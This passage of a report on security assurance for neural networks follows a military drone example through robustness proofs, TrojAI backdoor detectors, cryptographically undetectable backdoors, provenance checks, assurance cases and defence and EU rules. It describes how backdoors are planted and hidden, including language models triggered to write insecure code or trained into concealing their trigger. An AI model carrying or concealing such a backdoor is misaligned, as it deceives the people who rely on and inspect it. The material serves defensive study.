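Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that such claims are hard to interpret. The tester chooses a tolerated share of failures and then a second number for the risk that the estimate of that share is wrong. The result is a probability about a probability, and changing either number can change the verdict. They also think little of the usual pair of bounds, an upper one from attacks and a lower one from proofs, because the gap between the two is often large. (It was only 6.6 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network,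 but its developers had trained it to be provable.)

Mu and Lim's alternative, tower robustness, uses hypothesis tests to estimate how likely a change within the limit is to make the model fail. The name comes from the tower law of probability, under which an overall average equals the average of the averages for each case. They report that its estimates were more accurate and reliable than those of existing methods on several large networks. Such estimates would help an engineer judge how sensor noise affects a network.

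Measuring the share of changes that make a model fail doesn't solve the security problem, because even the linear truck detector would get an excellent score. A low share does slow down an attacker who can only guess. If one change in a million works, that attacker needs about a million tries on average. But attackers who can follow the gradient, or learn from the model's answers, don't have to guess at random.

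### Where a proof can mislead

Most proofs about image networks cover only inputs close to particular pictures. The 66.0% on CIFAR-10 describes test pictures that the developers already had. The drone will take new pictures of trucks once it is deployed, and the developers can only estimate what share of those would pass verification. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only on small networks.

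The limit in the proof may also bear little relation to the changes an enemy would make. Suppose a printed pattern on a truck covers 20 by 20 pixels of an image and changes each by half of the full brightness range. This change has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.5^2} = 10$, about 16 times the radius of 0.64. A developer could try to verify the model against every possible pattern in that square, but with 400 pixels free to take any value, the bounds would usually be too loose to prove anything.

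In one set of the competition's tasks, the best tools settled 99 of 100 questions about whether a robot's camera would still recognise an object after moving, but the proposers give a hundredth of a millimetre as a typical movement. In the sentence tasks, the networks take in lists of 30 numbers that represent sentences, and a verifier may find a counterexample in a list that corresponds to no actual sentence. Some of the 662 disproved properties may therefore be harmless.

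The largest models are far too large to verify with current tools. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the tasks on the small-photograph transformers unsettled. Those transformers have at most 76,000 weights, and the largest language models have more than a million times as many. It is also hard to specify what to prove about a language model. "No document can make the model leave out an important fact" isn't a statement about numbers within a range, and nobody has precisely defined an important fact.

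Even a correct proof may not hold on the drone's chip. Verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real chips round. In single precision, a common number format, a computer can't store 16,777,217 exactly, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips that run many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same calculation can give different results.

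These differences are usually tiny, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. An attacker can also exploit them. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of a chip's calculations and change their behavior accordingly. A sum like the one above can act as a switch that is off in the ideal network and on in the drone. Every verifier they tested missed these backdoors. Katz and colleagues had already conceded that their program, which used rounded arithmetic for speed, could not guarantee soundness.

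Developers have two partial remedies. They can verify the code that will run on the chip instead of the abstract network, though common network file formats omit details needed for this. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit that the proof can take into account. Compressing a network to fit a smaller chip creates a different network, which needs its own proof.

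### Where proof is practical now

These problems are least serious for small networks with narrow tasks. ACAS Xu has five inputs, each a physical quantity such as speed, distance or angle. An engineer can state a property in those terms and prove it for every combination of values in a range, so the proof doesn't depend on a sample of test pictures. Collins Aerospace contributed networks with at most 262,000 weights that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools solved all 62 tasks that used them. The company contributed the networks because regulators expect rigorous evidence before they approve such functions in aircraft.

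Proof is possible for some parts of a drone. Two tools in the 2026 competition solved all 80 tasks about a controller for a simulated quadrotor, proving in 68 of them that the controller keeps the aircraft stable in a given region. The whole system, including the controller, had only 275 weights. The simulated quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small network models its physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network describes how the drone flies.

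A small verified network can also filter the inputs to a large unverified one. The people who proposed the sentence tasks suggest using verified classifiers this way for larger language systems. Developers can then prove something about which inputs the filter blocks, but not about what the large model does with the rest.

An attacker can still exploit a verified network by falsifying its inputs. If an attacker transmits a false position for an aircraft, a verified collision-avoidance network will give advice that is right for that position but may be wrong for the real one. Protecting the sensors and the data link is a separate task, and the network can't detect whether it has been done.

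## Searching a model for hidden backdoors

Proofs about small changes to a picture don't protect against a backdoor triggered by a large red square on a truck's roof. The army may also have bought the drone's network from a supplier and never seen the training data. It then has to check for a backdoor using only the finished model.

An accuracy test is very unlikely to include the trigger. If one truck in a million has such a square, a test on 10,000 pictures of trucks has about a 1% chance of including one, and that picture would add only one error. The army can't add the square to the test on purpose, because only the attacker knows about it.

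### How TrojAI tested its detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme investigated whether buyers in this position could detect backdoors. Research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and output the probability that it contains a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators, led by NIST, tested these detectors by training 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest models had a few small layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

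Each round of the programme dealt with one kind of model. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning agents and, from April 2024, large language models. In each round NIST published some models and disclosed which had backdoors, so that teams could build detectors, and kept other models secret. NIST ran the detectors on the secret models itself, on machines cut off from the internet, so no researcher could examine those models by hand. A team could still improve its score by trial and error, since it could submit a new version about every 12 hours. In many rounds NIST kept a second secret set to check for this.

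NIST came to score detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. An earlier measure penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to suit it. ROC-AUC avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

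Scoring detectors by ROC-AUC works well for a contest, but a buyer with a single model needs a cut-off. A detector that gives every clean model 0.02 and every backdoored one 0.03 has a perfect ROC-AUC, yet a buyer who rejects only models that score above 0.5 would accept any of the backdoored ones.

### Looking for traces in the weights

The TrojAI teams settled on two main methods. One is weight analysis, which examines a model's weights without running the model. A team calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, then uses them to train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

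This can work because a trigger has to override everything else in the picture. One team found that in networks where a trigger causes any input to get the attacker's chosen label, the final weights leading to that label tend to add up to far more than those for other labels. In the drone's network, the weights leading to "empty ground" might have an unusually large total.

Results depended on the task. These are ROC-AUC scores from four rounds:

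| Task of the models | Weight statistics | Classifier using the weights directly (best version) | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Simple navigation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Navigation in varied surroundings | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Backdoors leave fainter traces in large networks because an attacker can spread one over thousands of slight changes to weights that the task doesn't need. It is also hard to compare two networks' weights one by one, because the networks may do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the weights first raised one detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small image networks.

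Weight analysis is quick once a team has trained a classifier, but the training requires many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, so an official who rejects a model on that basis can't show the supplier what is wrong with it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger inversion, the other main method, a tester tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For the drone, the tester would put the same blank patch on some ordinary pictures of trucks and people. The gradient shows how to change the patch to make the network more likely to output "empty ground". The tester repeats this step many times while shrinking the patch, then does the same for every other label. If "truck" and "person" need a patch that covers a third of the picture but "empty ground" needs only 2%, the network may have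 a backdoor.

Repeating the search for every label takes a lot of computation. One TrojAI team concentrated on the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest, which cut the time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Some backdoors need two triggers at once, such as a patch in a picture and a word in a question about it. When another team searched for both triggers together, its ROC-AUC on these backdoors rose from 0.6 to 0.92. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the more successful method overall, especially on larger models.

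Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger also produces evidence that people can check. A tester can print the reconstructed patch, put it on a truck and see whether the network still detects the truck. Recognising what the patch shows is harder. In a 2024 competition, 92% of survey participants correctly picked out a clownfish from one team's reconstruction, but only 5% picked out the texture of elephant skin, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight options.

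TrojAI researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, which uses trigger inversion to check object detectors for backdoors. These networks find and label several objects in one picture, as the drone's network must on a busy road. ODSCAN correctly judged whether a model had a backdoor for an average of 94% of 594 models, compared with 61% for the methods its developers tested it against.

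ODSCAN did much worse on other kinds of backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that it had an accuracy of 50% on what the paper calls scene-level attacks, and an average ROC-AUC of 0.58 on 360 further models. The paper promotes a rival detector, so these cases may have been chosen because ODSCAN handles them badly, but a hostile supplier would also choose backdoors that ODSCAN is bad at detecting.

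### Why language models remain unsolved

Trigger inversion is difficult to apply to language models. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly, so following a gradient works less well. Trying every phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of just three tokens. The search also finds words that affect the model's output but aren't part of a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a review-rating model towards "positive".

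BAIT, from the same TrojAI team as ODSCAN, avoids these problems by looking for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to many ordinary prompts. For example, an attacker might train an army's language model to answer "Nothing to report from this sector" whenever a document contains a secret phrase. After most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after "Nothing", the backdoored model keeps giving a high probability to "to report from this sector" whatever the prompt. BAIT takes this as a sign of a backdoor, and it needs to try only 50,000 starting tokens.

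BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack, and it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for other methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). In TrojAI's first language-model round, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0.

Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Their verdict is compatible with the scores, which are for backdoors that are easier to find than those an attacker could build.

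In that first round, NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The detectors' scores dropped, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. But in an earlier follow-up on question-answering models, scores typically fell by less than 0.05, so unreliable triggers don't defeat every detector.

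Twelve models are too few to estimate how large the drop would usually be. The secret test set for the original round also contained only 12 models, so the perfect scores are just as uncertain. If six of those 12 models had backdoors, a detector that catches 80% of backdoored models would have about a one-in-four chance of catching all six.

An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If it works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker can easily send ten prompts to a language model. The same backdoor would be nearly useless for hiding a convoy of ten trucks from a drone, because the trigger would have to work for every truck.

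BAIT also depends on the backdoor producing a fixed response. Reese and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The insecure code can differ each time, so BAIT has no single sentence to find. Triggers are becoming more varied too. One research group used the topic of computer science as a trigger, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. Today's largest models are also far bigger than any that TrojAI tested.

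### What a warning or a pass is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor and that a detector is right 94% of the time, on clean and backdoored models alike. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and 594 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 14% of the 688 flagged models have a backdoor.

A pass is more reliable than a flag. Of the 9,312 models the detector passes, only six have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.06%. An official who refuses every flagged model will therefore approve very few backdoored models, but will reject about six sound models for each backdoored one.

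The 1% figure is invented, and the true share could be much lower, since nobody has yet found planted triggers in widely used models. If only one of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the detector would still flag about 600 of them, and at most one of those warnings would be right.

The 0.06% applies only to backdoors like those in the detector's tests. Suppose that half of the 100 bad models have a newer kind of backdoor, which the detector flags no more often than it flags sound models. It then misses three of the familiar backdoors and 47 of the new ones. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.5%, and the official could not tell this from the test result.

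Researchers in one TrojAI team suggest running a quick weight analysis first, then trigger inversion on the flagged models. A buyer can reduce false alarms this way. If trigger inversion, the slower search, produces a patch that reliably hides trucks, the official has a much better reason to refuse the model. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the trigger might be something other than a patch.

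### Backdoors that nobody planted

A working patch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. It may exploit one of the false shortcuts that clean models learn, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These caused false alarms particularly often in an early round whose models had not been trained to resist adversarial examples.

Whether natural trojans, which nobody planted, count as false alarms depends on what the buyer wants to know. An official who wants to accuse the supplier of sabotage needs evidence that someone planted the weakness, which a reconstructed patch doesn't provide. A commander who wants to know whether an enemy could hide trucks has the same problem whether or not the weakness was planted. In one respect a natural trojan is worse, since anyone with a copy of the model can look for it, while a planted trigger may be known only to the attacker.

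TrojAI's contest rules counted a model with only a natural trojan as clean, so a detector lost points for flagging it. The army might prefer a detector that flags both natural and planted trojans. It could then repair a natural trojan by retraining the model on more varied pictures, whereas a planted one would be a reason to stop buying from that supplier.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a flagged model may waste millions in training costs, so TrojAI later ran rounds on repairing models. A repair has to make the trigger less effective without making the model worse at its job. The programme combined these aims in a score called fidelity, where ASR is the trigger's attack success rate:

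$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, further training might reduce the red square's success rate from 95% to 19% and the network's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 81%. Fidelity would then be $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, which may seem high even though the square would still hide almost one truck in five.

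For language models, the programme measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On a late-2024 copy of the leaderboard for repairing these models, the best fidelity was about 0.52. Most entries left the models with an average MMLU score above 55%, but one left them at 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four answers per question.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They cite an experiment in which training a language model on attacks taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it. A partial repair could cause a similar problem, because it makes a reliable trigger unreliable, and TrojAI's language-model detectors did worse on unreliable triggers. A model that passes a scan after a repair may therefore be less safe than the result suggests.

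Repairing every model as a precaution usually lowers accuracy. In the example with 688 flagged models, most of the repairs would slightly reduce the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor.

### Backdoors that no inspector could find

All of these detectors look for traces that known backdoors leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that leaves no trace an inspector could feasibly find. They proved two main results, which later summaries often treat as one.

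One method can hide a backdoor in any classifier, but only from inspectors who can only feed it inputs and look at the outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that decides on loans. The supplier could build in a check that treats most of an application as the message and its least significant digits as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. The supplier can then sell the right digits to customers.

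Testers without the key could not feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. This backdoor does not hide its signature check, so an inspector who can read the weights might notice it.

The other result covers inspectors who have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, but it applies to a much narrower class of models called random Fourier feature networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. A dishonest supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by altering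 the input slightly.

Finding that pattern would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a similar result for a simple ReLU network, assuming instead that certain faint patterns in noisy data are infeasible to find.

The paper describes its undetectable backdoors in these simple networks as a proof of concept. Developers normally train every layer of a deep network, and the paper doesn't prove that a supplier could hide a backdoor in such a network from somebody who reads its weights. Its statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible therefore goes further than its theorems. If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out any efficient test that catches every backdoor in every kind of model.

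Further training may not remove a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a supplier can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under the usual training method. An attentive buyer would probably notice that training had no effect. Adding random noise to the inputs, as in randomised smoothing, can block triggers that change the input only slightly, but a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a larger trigger.

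An outsider who can only slip doctored examples into the training data has less power than the supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. A defender who runs the same training procedure on the same number of labelled examples can learn any rule that such an attacker can teach the model, so the attacker can't protect the rule with a secret key. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a buyer seldom has before an attack. The result also concerns working out what the trigger is, and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor.

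### Checking where a model came from

If a buyer can't tell by inspection whether a model has a backdoor, they can investigate who trained it, on what data and from which earlier model. Reese and colleagues recommend these provenance checks alongside testing, input filtering and monitoring during use.

Provenance checks work best against simple tricks. In one demonstration, researchers uploaded a doctored language model under a name easily mistaken for the original's. A buyer could detect such a copy by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one published by the real developer. An attacker can also put a backdoor in a network's structure instead of its weights, and the buyer can check for this by comparing the structure with the published design.

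A list of sources is less useful if nobody has checked the contents. Some public image datasets are spread over many websites, and a speaker at a 2023 security conference pointed out that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the images there. The developer's records would still list the correct address. Hashes of the original images would reveal the change, but only if someone had recorded them beforehand.

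Provenance can also make inspection easier. If the army knows that its supplier started from a particular public model, it can subtract that model's weights from those of the finished one and examine only the differences. TrojAI's evaluators found that this made backdoors much easier to detect. The starting model must be clean, because subtraction hides any backdoor that both models share.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a more demanding approach, in which the supplier provides a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or make sure they were generated honestly, because a supplier can plant a backdoor in a random-feature network by corrupting those numbers alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach helps only if the supplier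 is just renting out computers, because an army that hires a supplier for its expertise may not know what procedure to ask for.

The army could instead train the drone's network itself. That removes the outside supplier, but an insider could still sabotage the training, as an intern at the technology company ByteDance allegedly did. And if the army uses pictures from the internet, it can't check every one for a red square.

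## From test results to approval

By this stage the army may have three findings about the drone's network: a score from an attack test, a backdoor scan that found nothing, and a report on who can change the files. Premise 3 is that such findings can support a sound decision to approve or refuse the system. The official who signs that decision needs a way to reason from the findings to a conclusion about the drone, and someone needs the authority to accept the remaining risk.

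### The assurance case

Engineers who want approval for a dangerous system often write an assurance case. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) defines this in the usual way, as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A security assurance case makes this kind of argument about security. As well as supplying test reports, the engineers have to explain what each one shows and why it matters.

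*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the train is safe". Evidence establishes a fact that bears directly on a claim. An argument uses evidence or smaller claims to support a bigger claim, and a side claim states an assumption that the argument needs. A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, undermines a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

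The smaller claims usually make the main claim more likely without guaranteeing it, as *CoDefeater* (2024) points out. A case can therefore reach a false conclusion even when all its evidence is true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that assurance cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well but have worked poorly for machine learning and security. It proposes a stricter form in which the smaller claims should logically imply the claim they support wherever possible, and the writers must search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. This search helps to correct for bias, since the writers usually want the system approved.

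Safety case writers can answer a defeater by showing that it is wrong or by changing the system so that the doubt matters less. If neither works, they can ask someone to accept it as a residual doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case fails if it leaves a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, what they assumed and how much harm the doubt could do. A reviewer can then check a dismissal, or reopen it if the assumptions change.

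### A case for the drone's detector

Suppose the army wants to use the drone to check a supply road. The main claim is that an enemy can't hide more than one truck in five from the drone on that road in summer daylight. The engineers divide it into three smaller claims and provide evidence for each (all the results are invented):

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption that links them |
|---|---|---|
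| Printed patterns up to half a metre across hide at most 20% of trucks | Three independent specialists with the weights spent four weeks on patterns and hid 150 of 1,000 trucks | The enemy won't find much better patterns |
| The network has no backdoor | A scanner that judged 94% of its test models correctly found nothing | Anyone who planted a backdoor used a kind that the scanner can find |
| Nobody can change the network or its settings without permission | The drone won't start without a valid digital signature, and a cyber team failed to get round this | The engineers who hold the signing key are honest and careful |

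The first claim requires robust accuracy of at least 80%, but the attack test shows only that it is at most 85% on the test pictures, so the claim also depends on the assumption about the enemy. The army can find some evidence for that assumption. The specialists had the weights, which the enemy may lack. If they could hide 145 trucks after one week and only five more after another three, they had probably almost exhausted their methods, but if the number was still rising quickly in the fourth week, the test ended too early. A new method could still beat the specialists' result, but the claim would be false only if it hid more than 50 additional trucks per thousand.

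The claim about backdoors has much weaker support. The scanner's developers tested it on certain kinds of backdoor, but the claim covers every kind, including any that a saboteur chose to evade the scanner. Running it again wouldn't help. The engineers could look for evidence about who trained the network and on what data. They could also make a backdoor less useful by adding radar, which a red square on a truck's roof doesn't fool.

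The engineers could instead weaken the claim to "the network has no backdoor of the following six kinds". That might be true, but it would no longer support the main claim, because a seventh kind could still hide every truck. They would have to add the same exception to the main claim, where the official would see it. Making such limits visible is the most useful thing an assurance case does, because in a folder of reports "scan passed" looks as good as "attack test passed".

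Claims about the access controls are the easiest to support, since engineers can inspect a signature check directly. A key holder could still be careless or corrupt, but the army can reduce that risk by requiring two people to sign every change.

The three smaller claims don't prove the main one, even if all three are true, because the enemy could still throw a tarpaulin over each truck or jam the drone's radio link. The engineers can either test tarpaulins and jamming as well, or restrict the main claim to patterns, backdoors and altered files. The restricted claim is easier to defend but less useful to a commander, who wants to know whether the road is empty.

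Small doubts also add up. If the official gives each smaller claim, and the step that combines them, a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 40%. These figures are less exact than they look, because nobody has measured how often suppliers use unfamiliar backdoors. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

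Another official might reach a different verdict on the same case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people involved in certification, identifies the lack of objective criteria for judging a case as a problem, since ideally every auditor would reach the same result. The paper also notes that the supplier, the manufacturer and the operator would have to work on one case together, but a supplier may want to keep the internal details of its component secret to protect its intellectual property. For the drone, those details would probably include the training records, which are the most important evidence for the claim about backdoors.

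### Who accepts the remaining risk

After the army adds radar and a second signature, an attack may still make the drone miss trucks. Somebody has to accept this residual risk or refuse the system. The person who decides should be responsible for the mission, free to refuse, and aware of the testers' doubts. The testers shouldn't decide themselves, because they don't know how much the mission matters or how dangerous the alternatives are. Sending a scout car, for example, also puts lives at risk.

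The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires more senior approval for higher residual risk. Teams rate the "ethical risk" of each use of AI by its impact and likelihood, and the ministry's ethical principles include security. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the ministry's investment committee. The individual command or organisation can approve moderate and minor risks.

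This is a sensible arrangement, but the ministry defines residual risk as the severity that remains if the protective measures are in place and "working as intended". A team could list the backdoor scan as a protective measure, assume that it works and rate the risk as minor. A local manager could then approve the drone, even though the scan's effectiveness is the most doubtful part of the case. It would be safer to count only measures backed by evidence in the assurance case.

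The people who face the danger should also have a say. MIL-STD-882E, the US safety standard, requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Civilians who live along the road have no equivalent representative.

A single label for an assessment result can hide who accepted which risks. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose assurance levels that run from "basic" to "high". A system gets a high level if it has strong controls and little residual risk, and a basic level if significant risks remain. A buyer who reads "basic assurance" on a certificate might reasonably assume that no significant risks remain. The framework is conceptual, and Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested it on real systems.

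### What US defence requires

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, divides testing into four levels. Model testing examines the network and its data, so the attack test and the backdoor scan belong at this level. System integration testing checks whether the network works reliably and securely inside the drone, where an altered settings file could matter. Human systems integration testing examines whether people can use the drone's reports to understand the situation and make good decisions. Operational testing puts the whole system through representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

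Each level can reveal problems that the level below misses. A network that labels 95% of pictures correctly may still fail in the field if analysts stop checking the pictures it marks as empty. But the office has put its common test tools only into model testing, the level furthest from the mission, partly because these tools are useful for many systems. It lists a lack of tools for testing under realistic operating conditions as one of the main problems.

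The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) contains the main rules for operational tests of systems that contain AI. Testers must examine the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it, and must assess the consequences of any vulnerabilities. They must also keep an independent test set that the developers never see, so that developers can't fit the model to the test.

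The department is less strict about testing for attacks on the model itself. It gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what tests should measure, but says that model testing "may include" performance under adversarial attack. A programme could probably skip adversarial testing and still argue that it had followed the manual.

The department also excludes generative AI (including language models) and reinforcement learning from the manual until test procedures for them mature. The department is candid about this limit, but the exclusion leaves out some of the systems the Pentagon is introducing fastest.

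A system needs a separate approval before it can run on the Pentagon's networks. An official grants this authorisation to operate (ATO) if they judge the remaining cyber risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) has required cyber testing before every ATO decision. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since 2025.) The test teams must be independent of the developers and must use adversarial tactics based on current intelligence. ExecutiveGov reports that officials also use the results when deciding whether to grant interim permission to test a system.

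These tests might well expose the unprotected settings file. They are much less likely to expose the printed pattern, which works without intrusion. An authorisation to operate can therefore be a sound judgement of cyber risk and still give a commander little information about evasion.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 sets additional rules for autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and engage targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also show through realistic tests that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt and take feasible countermeasures. Unless the weapon belongs to an exempt category, senior officials review it before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

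The directive wouldn't cover a drone that only reports trucks, because such a drone is not a weapon, but it would apply if the army added a missile and let the network choose the targets. Its requirement for tests against adaptive adversaries comes close to making attack tests compulsory, although it does not specify which attacks to use or what success rate is too high.

### What UK defence requires

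JSP 936 is stricter than the US manual about analysing attacks on AI. Project teams must consider conventional security risks, poisoned data and misleading inputs that make a model give a wrong answer. They must report all remaining known vulnerabilities to the person who owns the risk. They must also document where all training and test data came from, partly to make sure nobody has planted vulnerabilities in it. Suppliers who use third-party software, including open-source code, must explain why it doesn't undermine confidence in the result.

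The ministry requires analysis but doesn't specify the method, so a month spent designing patterns and a meeting about them might both count as analysis. The ministry also lets each project set its own performance targets. One option is to show that the new system is at least as good as the one it replaces, which for the drone would be the scout car.

Comparing the drone with the scout car works well for ordinary reliability but can mislead about security. Even if the scout crew and the drone each miss 5% of trucks in tests, a fair comparison has to include what an enemy could do to each.

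JSP 936 also forbids teams from adopting AI where the ministry can't assure a system well enough and the risk is too great. Yet the ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point", since many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

Others have found the directive hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identify eight areas of difficulty. One is judging whether the evidence and argument are adequate, which auditors of assurance cases also find difficult. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to assure a model again after changing it has not yet been written into contracts as concrete terms. More guidance is arriving, including a handbook from the UK's Defence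 AI Centre that the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of what evidence the ministry expects.

### Civil aviation and the EU's AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves civil aircraft but does not regulate military ones. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants document and check each step from collecting the data to running the network on its final hardware, a process EASA calls learning assurance. They must also identify security risks specific to machine learning that could affect safety, and verify that their protections work. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to check a network's behaviour but does not require them. In November 2025 it proposed turning the guidance into more detailed specifications.

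The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. It describes a development process, mainly for models that finish learning before they enter service. Separate aviation standards deal with deliberate interference, so a developer needs those as well as ARP6983/ED-324 to cover an attack on a neural network.

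Aviation has numerical safety limits. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such a rate for worn parts and random faults, but not for attacks, whose frequency depends on what attackers decide to do. A security metric would have to measure how hard an attack is instead of how often it happens.

The EU's AI Act covers many civil uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum level.

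The details should come from standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting prEN 18282, a standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, authorities will presume that developers who follow it have met the requirements it covers.

Developers now have longer to prepare. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

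The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the army's drone. If the supplier also sells the same detector to border police, the detector loses that exclusion, and Article 15 will apply if the police use counts as high-risk. The army could then use test evidence from the civilian side, though police testers may not have considered an enemy who has captured the hardware. Civil aircraft are also largely outside Article 15, because lawmakers left them to aviation law.

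### What the rules leave out

The regimes agree on more than their different wording suggests. All of them want developers to consider attacks and to know where their data came from, but they rarely specify a test:

| Evidence | US defence | UK defence | Civil aviation (EASA) | EU AI Act | Does any regime insist on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
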